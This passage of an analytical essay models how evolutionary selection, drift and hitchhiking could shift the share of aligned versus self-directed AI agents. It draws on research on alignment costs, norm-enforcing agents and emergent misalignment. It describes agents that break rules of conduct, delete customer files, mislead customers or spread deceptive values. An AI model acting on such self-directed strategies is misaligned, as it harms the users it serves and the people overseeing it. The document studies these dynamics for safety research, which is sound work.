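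Insurers and regulators could make harm to outsiders expensive. Suppose a self-directed agent has a 1 percent chance per generation of causing damage worth five times its revenue. An insurer must charge at least 5 percent of revenue to cover it, which would cancel a 5 percent cost of alignment. This works only if the law holds the developer or customer liable and the insurer can tell aligned agents from self-directed ones. If it charges both the same premium, the 5 percent handicap remains and the aligned share keeps falling.

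A regulator's penalty works similarly. If it reduces the copying of self-directed agents by a fraction $\pi$ and never hits the wrong agent, then

$$s = 1 - \frac{1-c}{1-\pi}$$

which is negative whenever $\pi$ exceeds $c$. With $c$ = 5 percent and $\pi$ = 10 percent, aligned agents have a 5.6 percent advantage. The sign is therefore partly a property of the environment. Brennan and colleagues make the same point with the agent that always puts its task first. Its lineage, which dies out once conduct matters, grows fastest in a training environment that rewards only finished tasks.

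The cost may also grow. As competition tightens and switching becomes easier, $\eta$ rises, and the same loss of quality drives away more users. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was adopted less widely. He cautions that the products also differed in other ways. He also expects today's techniques to stop working at some point on more capable models, so developers would not be able to keep shortening the delay just by improving their existing process.

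Longer tasks increase the cost of alignment because small differences at each step accumulate. If an aligned agent is 0.1 percentage points more likely to stop or fail at each step, it completes 1 percent fewer 10-step jobs and 39 percent fewer 500-step jobs. Misconduct also accumulates, so an agent with a 0.1 percent chance per step of deleting a customer's files will do so in 39 percent of 500-step jobs. Longer tasks magnify whichever difference is larger, and customers may not notice misconduct that harms someone else.

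Methods with a lower alignment tax have the opposite effect, and *Alignment Pretraining* notes that developers are more likely to adopt them. A small tax measured on deployed systems is therefore hard to interpret, because alignment may have become less costly or developers may have dropped the costly parts.

### Two errors in using the number

Measuring the cost of alignment once and treating it as fixed is an error, because a selection coefficient compares two types and can change when either of them does. In the earlier example, the population starts 90 percent aligned and aligned agents have a 5 percent handicap. If rivals adopt the same safety training after 10 generations, perhaps because a law requires it, the handicap disappears and the aligned share stays at 84 percent. With a constant handicap, it would fall to 50 percent by generation 43. Safety training still has a cost after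 rivals adopt it, but it no longer reduces the aligned share.

The effect of delay on fitness depends even more strongly on rivals. A forum post, *brainstorm of things that could force an ai team to burn*, argues that a safety-conscious group needs more than a year of lead when it reaches human-level general AI, because alignment will take time. A developer with an 18-month lead stays in front after a one-year delay, but one with a six-month lead falls behind, so no single value of $s$ describes both.

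The other error is to quote a cost without the length of a generation, since the same handicap compounds to far more when it applies every quarter than when it applies every year. Lo and Zhao warn that the limit on alignment they calculate from the cost per cycle changes with the unit of time. A benchmark loss has no unit of time, so anyone converting it to a fitness difference has to state how often customers and investors act on it.

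## Testing whether human rewards can cover the cost

Agents that bear a cost $c$ in every generation become less common unless they are rewarded for serving people. Customers, investors and governments can offset the cost by giving more compute, data or money to agents that treat people well. Lo and Zhao calculate how large these rewards must be and how accurately people must direct them.

### Rewards in normal times and repairs after failures

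In the model, each AI generation lasts three months to a year and is either normal or, with probability $p$, a shock. A shock affects every instance of a lineage at once, for example because their shared weights turn out to be faulty or their data centres lose power.

In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves $m$ offspring and an aligned one leaves $m(1-c)$. If people reward an instance, it leaves another $mB$. In a shock, an instance leaves only the $h_A$ offspring that its lineage can restore without help, plus $h_H$ more if people restore it. People reward or restore an aligned instance with probability $a$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-a$. The targeting accuracy $a$ is one half if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

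| Average offspring | Shock (probability $p$) | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $a h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 - c + aB)$ |
| Self-directed | $(1-a) h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 + (1-a)B)$ |

Let $r = 2a - 1$, the difference between the two probabilities of receiving help. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that an aligned instance gains $r h_H$ offspring in a shock and $m(rB - c)$ in a normal generation. If

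$$rB \ge c$$

aligned instances do at least as well in both cases, and selection favours full alignment.

The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Relatedness measures how strongly the benefit flows to carriers of the same gene, while $r$ in Lo and Zhao's model measures how strongly human help flows to aligned instances. The resemblance is mostly mathematical, because an aligned instance helps people, who are not its kin, and receives its benefit from them.

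With a 10 percent cost and perfect targeting, the reward has to be 10 percent of an instance's normal yield. It has to be 12.5 percent at $a = 0.9$ and 50 percent at $a = 0.6$. At $a = 0.6$, people spend an average of 30 percent of normal yield on each aligned instance to make up for a 10 percent cost, because self-directed instances also collect rewards and aligned ones must stay ahead of them.

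If $a$ is one half, $r$ is zero and no reward is large enough, so benefits that every lineage shares cannot favour alignment. Suppose aligned agents make people so much richer that people spend twice as much on AI of every kind. Both types then leave twice as many offspring, but only the aligned type bears the fitness cost, so its odds still fall by 10 percent per generation.

### The favoured share when rewards fall short

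Alignment can survive even when rewards do not cover its cost, because it also works as insurance. Let $f$ be the fraction of a lineage's instances that act in an aligned way. Shocks hit all of them together, so the lineage with the highest average logarithmic growth again dominates in the long run. Without rewards or self-restoration, that growth rate is

$$p \ln\big[h_H(1-a+fr)\big] + (1-p)\ln\big[m(1-fc)\big]$$

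Raising $f$ increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance. The general solution, which also allows for rewards and self-restoration, is

$$f^* = \underbrace{p\,\frac{1+(1-a)B}{c-rB}}_{\text{hedge}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\frac{1-a}{r}}_{\text{leakage}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}}_{\text{substitution}}$$

A result below 0 means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The hedge term is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the net cost. Leakage is the protection self-directed instances receive by mistake. Substitution is the protection a lineage provides for itself.

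Suppose the shock probability is 0.02, the cost is 0.10, and there are no rewards or self-restoration. With perfect targeting, both deductions are zero and the favoured share is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. A lineage with that share loses 2 percent of its offspring in a normal generation. In a shock, it keeps only the fifth of its instances that people restore. A fully self-directed lineage loses nothing in normal generations, but the first shock eliminates it, after 50 generations on average (12.5 to 50 years, depending on cycle length).

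At $a = 0.9$, leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.12 and the favoured share falls to about 0.08. The share reaches zero at $a \approx 0.855$. So people who correctly direct 85 percent of their help still get no alignment in the long run, although selection may take many human generations to remove the alignment that already exists.

Small rewards change these figures considerably.

| Targeting accuracy | No reward | $B$ = 5% | $B$ = 10% | $B$ = 12.5% |
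|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

The favoured share rises steeply as $rB$ approaches $c$, because the net cost in the denominator of the hedge term shrinks towards zero. It can reach 1 slightly before the reward covers the whole cost, because the insurance covers the rest. At $a = 0.95$ and $B$ = 10 percent, for instance, $rB$ is only 0.09, but selection already favours full alignment.

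Even a positive aligned share may be too small to benefit people on balance. In the formula for human population growth given earlier, AI activity has a net benefit only if the aligned share exceeds $\beta_-/(\beta_+ + \beta_-)$, where $\beta_+$ is the benefit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ the harm of self-directed activity. A share of 0.20 is enough only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit.

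Lo and Zhao tested how often the favoured share meets this threshold by drawing 400,000 combinations of parameters, with shock probabilities from 0.1 to 5 percent and costs from 2 to 50 percent. Without rewards or self-restoration, it met the threshold in 2.4 percent of the draws. This rose to 10.7 percent with a reward of 5 percent and 36.4 percent with a reward of 20 percent. They chose the ranges for illustration, so these figures don't estimate real-world probabilities. But the comparison suggests that rewards in normal times matter much more than rescue after rare disasters.

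There are also reasons to doubt the insurance itself. Lo and Zhao know of no recorded event that matches their definition of a shock, in which every instance that nobody restores disappears, and ordinary outages fall far short of it. The insurance also requires people to restore aligned copies and leave self-directed copies of the same model unrepaired. But Lo and Zhao's own example of a repair is a software patch, which serves every instance that depends on it. If most repairs work this way, targeting within a lineage is close to random. People could still choose which developer's systems to restore first, but the model uses a different rule.

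The formula also requires copies to act independently. If they all make the same choice, selection favours full alignment in the example only when targeting accuracy is at least 99.4 percent. At 99 percent, selection favours zero alignment, whereas a lineage of independent copies would be 19 percent aligned.

### How autonomy and free-riding remove the effect

The substitution term grows as AI systems become able to recover without people. With perfect targeting and the same shock probability and cost, the favoured share reaches zero once a lineage can restore about 20 percent as much as people can. At $a = 0.9$, the share reaches zero at about 6 percent.

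This ability may also take up some of a lineage's yield. Suppose the lineage can put part of its normal yield into either serving people or its own backup systems. In a shock, each unit put into backups restores $\zeta$ offspring, and each unit put into serving people restores $r h_H/c$. Lo and Zhao show that, provided shocks are no more frequent than $c$, selection favours whichever restores more offspring per unit and eliminates the other. More effective backups therefore don't change the favoured aligned share until $\zeta$ passes $r h_H/c$, when the share drops straight to zero.

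Growth of the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed total, each instance receives less as the number of instances rises. Suppose a lineage can at first restore for itself 5 percent as much as people would restore for it. With perfect targeting, the favoured share is about 0.15. After the AI population grows fourfold, self-restoration equals 20 percent of what people offer each instance, and the favoured share is almost zero. Whether the loss lasts depends on whether AI lineages can keep growing without human help. If they cannot, shocks cut their numbers, each remaining instance receives more help, and alignment can return.

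People can undermine the effect too. Checking how an agent behaves costs time and money, and someone who skips the checks still benefits from the aligned agents that other people's checks sustain. Lo and Zhao model two kinds of people, those who target their help and those who help at random. If targeting is perfect for the first kind, average accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is their share. In the example above, accuracy has to exceed 0.855, so at least 71 percent of people have to do the checking. The difference in growth between the two kinds is

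$$\kappa\,\Lambda\, f^* \beta_+ - c_T$$

where $c_T$ is the cost of checking, $\Lambda$ the weight of AI activity in human growth and $\kappa$ the fraction of the benefit that only the people who check receive. If everyone benefits equally, $\kappa$ is zero, the difference is negative and targeting dies out. If $\kappa$ is large enough, targeting can sustain itself, but only above a critical share, because checking pays nothing while too few people do it to produce any alignment.

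In Lo and Zhao's model, these habits spread through differences in human reproduction, which takes generations. Free-riding could spread much faster. A company that cancels its audits to save money lowers $a$ within a budget year, and its competitors have a reason to do the same. Insurers or regulators that make each buyer pay for harm would raise $\kappa$, because buyers who check would then keep more of the benefit.

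### Matching what the environment rewards

The insurance effect is easier to see in a model without restoration. Brennan and colleagues build it around the earlier case of a lineage whose copies choose between a task, which the environment rewards in 80 percent of generations, and a rule of conduct. Let $q$ be the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, and let a lineage send a fraction $f$ of its copies to the task. Its long-run growth rate is

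$$\ln m + q \ln f + (1-q)\ln(1-f)$$

where $m$ is the number of offspring of a successful copy. The maximum is at $f = q$. The fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, a pattern known as probability matching.

A lineage that always does the task lasts five generations on average, and about one in nine such lineages survives ten. The 80/20 lineage survives both kinds of generation, although it needs an $m$ above about 1.65 to grow. A lineage that sends 95 percent of its copies to the task also survives, but it grows more slowly, and after ten generations its geometric mean size is about a quarter of the 80/20 lineage's. Lo and Zhao's formula gives the same matching result in the special case of perfect targeting, no rewards and no self-restoration, where the favoured aligned share approaches the shock probability as the cost of alignment approaches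 100 percent.

Matching depends on strong assumptions. Every copy must face the same rewarded action in a given generation, copies that chose the other action must leave no offspring, and the lineage must be so large that the shares are exact. The odds of each action being rewarded must also stay constant and not depend on what the agents do.

Brennan and colleagues relax two of these assumptions. If a copy that breaks the rule keeps 10 percent of its offspring, the best share for the task rises from 80 to 89 percent. If it keeps 20 percent or more, always doing the task is best, even though the environment still rewards good conduct a fifth of the time. The best share also rises when the rewarded action is not always the same for all copies. If it is the same in only half of the generations and drawn separately for each copy in the rest, the best share is 88 percent. If it is always drawn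 separately, the best share is 100 percent.

The second case is probably closer to an ordinary market, where each customer judges the agent they hired. A platform that bans an entire model family for misconduct instead creates a common risk. In the model, the ban has to reduce the family's offspring by more than 80 percent before selection favours even a few copies that observe the rule.

A lineage can also reach the right mixture through learning, as well as selection. Brennan and colleagues study an agent that learns from how often the environment has rewarded the task in each situation, a process they call socialization when people give the rewards. After $n$ encounters with a situation, $k$ of which rewarded the task, the agent does the task with probability $(1+k)/(2+n)$. This probability converges to the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, but later rewards can undo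 what the agent has learned.

In the simulations, agents first met each situation about 139 times in an environment with human rewards. They then entered a sandbox, an isolated test environment that rewards only finished tasks. In situations where people had never rewarded the task, the counting agent broke the rule 13 percent of the time after 21 sandbox encounters. Small neural networks trained only on their latest observation broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four encounters. Networks that kept training on their full history resisted about as well as the counting agent. The networks were tiny and chose between two actions, so it is uncertain whether large language models would show the same pattern.

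### Agents that enforce sharing among themselves

In both models the reward comes from outside the AI population. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control entirely and asks whether agents could keep one another aligned. His agents run barley or hops farms. Each barley farmer meets a hops farmer, and they make beer if both agree to trade. Each agent gives a fraction $g$ of its beer to humans and invests the rest in taking over vacant farms.

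An agent's fitness is the beer it invests, $w_i = (1-g_i)T_i$, where $T_i$ is the probability that its trade goes through. The population shares of the types follow the continuous replicator equation, where $w_i/\bar w$ is the growth rate of type $i$.

If everyone trades with everyone, an agent that gives away half its beer has half the fitness of one that gives nothing, and selfish agents take over. The gifts do not help the aligned group either. In human societies, punishing cheats can spread because it makes the group more productive, but giving beer to humans slows the expansion of the farms that give it.

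Agents can change $T_i$ by refusing to trade, and Chassang assumes that each agent can observe its partner's principles before deciding whether to trade. An agent might trade only with partners who share with humans. This rule protects sharing at first, but nobody penalises agents that share and trade with anyone, and these agents may complete more trades. Once they are common, selfish agents can invade. Adding a rule to trade only with agents that follow the first rule leaves the same weakness, because nobody enforces the new rule. Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules fails in this way.

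A rule that refers to itself closes the gap. These agents, which he calls altruistic norm enforcers, share with humans and refuse any partner that lacks one of their own principles, including this one. A rare mutant then finds almost nobody to trade with. If a fraction $u$ of the population is selfish, the enforcers' fitness is $(1-g)(1-u)$ and the selfish agents' fitness is $u$. The enforcers win as long as

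$$u < \frac{1-g}{2-g}$$

which is one third when they give away half their beer.

By the same inequality, selfish agents need to reach only a third of the population to take over, whereas enforcers starting from a selfish population need two thirds. In a finite population where mutations keep arising, both takeovers eventually happen, but at any given time a selfish takeover is far more likely. With ten farms, equally likely mutations in both directions and a very low mutation rate, the enforcers' long-run share is about 0.2 percent.

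Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares and refuses trade only when its type forms a large enough majority. While in the minority, it behaves like a selfish agent, so it loses nothing. In the two-type model with rare mutations, such a population spends at least half its time in the state where everyone is a pragmatic enforcer and humans receive their share. The drawback is that, with $g$ at one half, sharing may begin only once pragmatic enforcers make up two thirds of the population.

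He also ran the game with language models. In each run, 100 farms followed short written constitutions for 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each round replaced 40 farms, and each farm had a 25 percent chance of having one of its principles rewritten. The results are averages over ten runs per constitution.

| Initial constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
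|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, trades with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Trades only with sharers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The ranking by share fits the theory, but norm enforcers gave humans hardly more beer than agents with the simpler rule, because their refusals prevented so much trade. Pragmatic enforcers did better on both measures, and the difference in total beer had p-values of about 5 percent. Their constitution was less strict than the theoretical one and still gave humans 30 percent when the partner was selfish.

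Sharing declined under all four constitutions. With the first three, it averaged about 6 percent in the last 20 rounds. Chassang set the rates of replacement and rewriting high to reduce computing costs, so the runs do not show how many years such a decline would take.

The mechanism also works only if agents can read each other's principles. Chassang points out that a published constitution does not show whether an agent applies it to every decision, and that checking may require information a company wants to keep secret. The mechanism also fails if production becomes concentrated, because an agent that can make beer without partners loses nothing when others refuse to trade with it.

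## Deciding whether values are selected, drift, or spread with capability

In the models of Lo and Zhao and of Chassang, serving people slows an agent's growth. Many values may have no such effect. Suppose the share of agents that mislead customers rises from 10 to 40 percent. These agents may have earned more because they misled people, which is selection. Misleading people may have made no difference to earnings, and the lineages that did it may have spread by luck, which is drift. Or those lineages may have written better software, and the habit spread along with the skill, which biologists call hitchhiking. A chart of the rising share would look much the same in each case, but making it unprofitable to mislead people would stop the rise only if selection caused it.

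### Whether final goals affect fitness

An agent's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, may have little influence on how it behaves while it competes. The argument that final goals are neutral, meaning that they don't affect fitness, depends on five premises.

1. Money, compute and influence help with almost any final goal, so agents with different goals all try to acquire them.
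2. An agent can postpone spending on its goal until competition ends, and loses nothing by waiting.
3. The agent can work out which behaviour gains resources fastest, and nothing in its values stops it from behaving that way.
4. Carrying the goal costs almost nothing, because a goal takes up a tiny part of the agent's memory.
5. Customers and developers don't treat agents differently because of goals that have not yet affected behaviour.

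If all five hold, an agent that ultimately wants to cure diseases and one that ultimately wants paper clips would accept the same contracts and reinvest the same profits. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) made a related assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one and gain about as much. He meant it for use in arguments and did not claim to have shown that it holds.

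Something similar may happen during training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training can reinforce the behaviour of both an AI that wants reward and an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Neutrality is therefore not reassuring, because competition won't remove harmful goals that don't reduce fitness.

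Several of the premises are doubtful. The second fails for any goal that concerns the present, because an agent that wants to help this year's patients can't wait until competition ends, and while it spends resources on them, a rival reinvests its own. Even a fitness disadvantage that shrinks towards zero can drive a lineage extinct. In an example from Harris, one lineage has a fitness of 1 in every generation and another has a fitness of $t/(t+1)$ in generation $t$. Both have the same long-run growth rate, yet the second lineage dies out. By generation 100 its fitness is only about 1 percent below its rival's, but it is already only about 1 percent of its rival's size. For a goal to be neutral in the long run, the fitness losses it causes must add up to a finite total over all generations.

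The first premise fails for an agent that values expansion itself. Such an agent would burn most of its resources to grow slightly faster, which makes no sense for an agent that wants to use them later. An agent that values expansion itself also has no reason to accept a deal in which everyone slows down.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai questioned whether people could copy every winning strategy, because people misjudge their own interests, an AI that defers to them will act on those mistakes, and nobody can copy a strategy too subtle to understand. Christiano accepted the related problem that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The third premise can also fail if lying gives an advantage and only some agents are willing to lie.

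Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that only a single agent or governing structure able to control evolution could prevent this kind of competition. It adds that even such a power might not preserve human values.

Neutrality is most plausible for capable agents that plan far ahead and care mainly about the distant future. It is much less plausible for today's agents, which probably don't plan around their lineage's future share and whose habits affect their work directly. It doesn't apply to alignment as Lo and Zhao define it unless human rewards happen to match its cost exactly.

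### Drift among a few lineages

A value that does affect fitness can still spread or disappear mostly by chance if there are few lineages. The standard model of drift, the Wright–Fisher model, has a fixed number $N$ of lineages. Each new lineage copies its values from one lineage of the previous generation, drawn at random with a probability proportional to fitness. Chance eventually leaves only one type. Let $p$ be the starting share of aligned lineages and $s$ their handicap. A formula that Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the probability that every lineage ends up aligned, which geneticists call fixation:

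$$u = \frac{e^{2Nsp}-1}{e^{2Ns}-1}$$

As $s$ approaches zero, $u$ approaches $p$, so a neutral type's probability of taking over equals its starting share. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves the same rule for text that language models keep rewriting. A neutral token (a word or word fragment) that fills $k$ of $M$ positions has probability $k/M$ of eventually filling all of them.

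The table gives the probability that aligned lineages take over if they start at 80 percent.

| Handicap per generation | 5 lineages | 1,000 lineages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 62% |
| 1% | 79% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 76% | 2 in a billion |

A 1 percent handicap almost guarantees that alignment disappears among 1,000 lineages, but even a 5 percent handicap barely changes the odds among five. Chance also works quickly in a small population. If four of five lineages start aligned and none has a handicap, one type takes over after about five generations on average, or 15 months to five years with Lo and Zhao's cycle lengths. Without chance, a 5 percent handicap would lower the aligned share only from 80 to 76 percent in that time. As a rough guide, selection outweighs drift only if $2Ns$ is well above 1, which requires a handicap well above 10 percent for five lineages and 0.05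 percent for 1,000.

The formula is an approximation. *Robust forward simulations of recurrent hitchhiking* (2013) uses it only for advantages below 10 percent because it overestimates the chance of takeover above that. The formula also assumes a large population, but for five lineages and a 5 percent handicap it is within one percentage point of an exact calculation.

Counting models would greatly overstate $N$. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than three million models by 2026, and that most models in public repositories derive from a few foundation models, the large models that developers adapt. If a trait comes from the foundation model, a thousand adaptations of that model count as one draw.

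Counting developers may understate $N$. Geneticists use the effective population size, which *Stochastic neutral fractions and the effective population size* (2025) defines as the size of a Wright–Fisher population with the same amount of drift as the real one. In a Wright–Fisher population of five lineages, luck typically moves an 80 percent share by 18 percentage points in one generation. A failed training run or a lawsuit could move a developer's share that much, but ordinary customer choices average out over millions of people. If luck typically moves the share by only 5 points, the effective size is 0.8 × 0.2/0.05² = 64, even with five developers. A 5 percent handicap then lowers the probability that alignment takes over to 28 percent, so whether chance outweighs selection among frontier developers depends on how large the random swings are.

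Slow turnover makes little difference here. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* shows that replacing only a fraction $\alpha$ of positions per generation raises the effective size by a factor of $1/[\alpha(2-\alpha)]$, which is 2.8 if a fifth are replaced. But selection also acts only on the replaced fraction, so for five lineages and a 5 percent handicap, the probability that alignment takes over rises only from 76 to 78 percent.

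Drift also makes it hard to learn from a single history. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) weighs both explanations for a disappearance that happened only once. In a population of five, the probability that aligned lineages vanish would be 20 percent under pure drift and 24 percent if they had a 5 percent fitness handicap. Their disappearance would be only 1.2 times as likely under selection, so it would be hardly any evidence that selection had occurred.

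### Hitchhiking on a capability

A neutral gene variant can become common because it sits near a favoured variant on the same chromosome. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) credits this idea to John Maynard Smith and John Haigh, who described it in 1974. The effect is stronger when an AI model is copied, because the copied weights carry all its traits at once.

Take a value held by 5 percent of agents, all from one lineage, and suppose that the lineage is more capable and has 10 percent higher fitness than the rest. The value itself does nothing for fitness. Its odds start at 1 to 19 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it reaches half the population after

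$$\frac{\ln 19}{\ln 1.1} \approx 31 \text{ generations}$$

which is about 8 to 31 years with Lo and Zhao's cycle lengths. A harmful value can spread in the same way. If the value costs its holders 5 percent of their fitness, their net advantage is 4.5 percent and they need 67 generations. The value stops spreading only if its cost exceeds 9.1 percent. Geneticists try to separate these cases in real genomes. *Rate and cost of adaptation in the Drosophila Genome* (2014) estimates how many differences between fruit fly species drift fixed and how many hitchhiking fixed, including mildly harmful ones.

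Hitchhiking does not favour any value by itself. If four fifths of lineages are aligned and breakthroughs are equally likely in all of them, the next breakthrough has an 80 percent chance of occurring in an aligned lineage. The expected aligned share is the same as under drift, but one type takes over sooner. An advantage does not guarantee takeover. In a population of five, one lineage with a 10 percent advantage has a 29 percent chance of eventually taking over, compared with 20 percent without the advantage.

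In biology, recombination breaks the link by shuffling genes from two parents. Developers can break it when a lineage acquires a rival's capability without its values, for example by retraining with a published method. Let a fraction $\rho$ of the lineages that lack the capability acquire it each generation and keep their own values. If the value starts at a share $x_0$ and the capability raises fitness by a fraction $g$, the value's final share is

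$$\frac{x_0}{x_0 + (1-x_0)\,\dfrac{\rho}{g+\rho}}$$

With $x_0$ = 5 percent and $g$ = 10 percent, the value reaches a final share of 37 percent if $\rho$ is 1 percent, 24 percent if $\rho$ is 2 percent and only 9.5 percent if $\rho$ is 10 percent. Frontier developers often match each other's advances within a few cycles, so hitchhiking may not spread a value much among them. Hitchhiking is a much greater concern when rivals catch up by copying the leader's weights, because they then copy its values too.

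Distillation is an intermediate case. It breaks the link between values and capability if the source model's outputs teach only the skill, but training data can also pass on other traits.

Merging, which combines the weights of several models, only partly breaks the link between values and capability. Averaging the weights of $N$ models reduces a change found in only one of them to $1/N$ of its strength. Gilestro tested this with copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a small set of added weights trained on a different kind of puzzle. On hard tasks, the averaged model scored 41 percent, no better than the best single specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 50 percent. If values dilute like skills, averaging a deceptive model with three honest ones would weaken the deception, but routing would leave the deceptive model intact. This is a guess, because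 Gilestro measured only skills.

Repeated merging also reduced accuracy. Gilestro followed three lineages of a smaller model for six generations, with each lineage learning a new skill every generation. Lineages that always merged with a contemporary fell from 65 to 27 percent accuracy, while lineages that never merged finished at 80 percent. In a version where lineages could skip merges that did not help, they skipped 44 percent at first and all of them by the sixth generation. Developers who see such losses will merge less, so values will stay tied to the lineage that carries them.

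### Selection on values and selection on capabilities

The multivariate breeder's equation, which the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979, combines selection on several traits at once. Let $k$ be capability and $v$ the aligned rate. For these two traits the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta \bar k \\ \Delta \bar v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} G_{kk} & G_{kv} \\ G_{kv} & G_{vv} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \beta_k \\ \beta_v \end{pmatrix}$$

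Here $\beta_k$ and $\beta_v$ measure how much relative fitness changes with one trait when the other stays fixed. The matrix $G$ contains the variances of the two traits and their covariance $G_{kv}$, counting only the differences that successors inherit. The equation follows from the Price equation if relative fitness is a linear function of both traits and copying adds no bias. Its second row is

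$$\Delta \bar v = G_{kv}\,\beta_k + G_{vv}\,\beta_v$$

The first term is the correlated response, the change in values caused by selection on capability. It can be large even if values have no effect on fitness. The second term is direct selection on values.

In one example, capability is measured in standard deviations, and one extra standard deviation raises fitness by 10 percent ($\beta_k$ = 0.10). The aligned rate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so $G_{vv}$ = 0.04, and fully aligned agents have 5 percent lower fitness than fully unaligned agents of equal capability ($\beta_v$ = −0.05). The correlation between capability and the aligned rate is −0.3, so $G_{kv}$ = −0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = −0.06. The average aligned rate then falls by 0.6 percentage points per generation because of selection on capability and by 0.2 points because of selection on values.

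A subsidy that exactly covered the 5 percent cost would therefore stop only a quarter of the decline. To keep the average steady, people would have to give fully aligned agents a 15 percent fitness advantage at equal capability (0.006/0.04). Without changing fitness, they could also train aligned models better until the correlation is zero, which would reduce the decline to 0.2 points per generation. Selection on values depends on what the market rewards and punishes. Selection on capability moves values only through $G_{kv}$, which depends on how developers train their models and on which lineages happen to exist.

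Chance has a strong influence when there are few lineages. Even if capability and alignment were unrelated in general, five independent lineages would typically show a correlation of about 0.5 in one direction or the other, because the standard deviation of a chance correlation between normally distributed traits is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of lineages. For 1,000 lineages it is 0.03. So the few leading developers will probably show some correlation between capability and alignment, and its direction may be due to chance.

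The equation forecasts well only over a few generations, because $G$ changes as lineages grow or disappear. In Eicher's simulation, a belief's effect on the world does not affect the test that determines which models reproduce, so actual values change only through their correlation with test scores.

### How closely values and capabilities are tied in trained models

The studies of safety training described earlier suggest a negative $G_{kv}$ in some models, since training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often lowered its accuracy. Other research examines whether teaching a model something narrow changes its values broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained to write code with security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona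 Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

This control matters for hitchhiking because the model practises writing the same flawed code in both versions, and only the apparent purpose differs. The broad change in values seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer's intentions, not on the skill. A developer may therefore be able to teach a risky skill without the bad values that often accompany it.

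*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated training domains share a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which exist before any narrow training. Removing these directions from the activity throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them more strongly to a model that had received no narrow training raised its misalignment further, up to 45.4 percent. Removing them from the weight updates instead had almost no effect, and editing the weights after training did not remove the misaligned disposition. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the broad misalignment worse.

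The link between narrow training and broad values already exists in the base model, and every model built on it may inherit that link. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work with models trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme-sports recommendations, and reports that researchers have found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that reached a similar training loss with better broad alignment. If developers who start from the same foundation model tend to get similar side effects, their lineages are not independent,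 and the effective population size for values is smaller than the number of developers.

These experiments do not settle the sign of $G_{kv}$. If the training that makes a model misaligned also makes it worse at its job, $G_{kv}$ would be positive and selection on capability would remove misaligned models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual measure of emergent misalignment does not separate it from a general loss of capability, and that the score shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold rates the same answers. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in each model before and after training, pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and also reports capability. That design can show whether one training run changes values and capability together. Estimating $G_{kv}$ for a market would also require value and capability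 scores for the competing lineages that customers choose between.

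## Adding copying errors and redesigned successors

A successor can differ from its parent by accident, or because someone, possibly the parent itself, designed it differently. The transmission term of the Price equation measures the difference in both cases but does not predict it. The simplest predictive model adds one parameter, the miscopying rate μ, which is the probability that a successor fails to keep its parent's values. What counts as a failure depends on how the developer makes the successor.

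### Four ways to make a successor

| Method | What carries over | What miscopying means |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Every parameter | New instructions or tools change how the same model behaves |
| Fine-tuning (further training of existing weights on new examples) | Most of what the weights encode | Training weakens a value that nobody meant to change |
| Distillation | Whatever the older model's outputs convey | The student misses a value, or acquires one that nobody meant to pass on |
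| Training a new model | The recipe, the data and the developer's habits | A similar recipe produces different values |

Most AI reproduction uses the first method, for which μ is close to zero. The other three methods are rare, but an error in one of them affects every instance that follows, so copying errors occur in batches.

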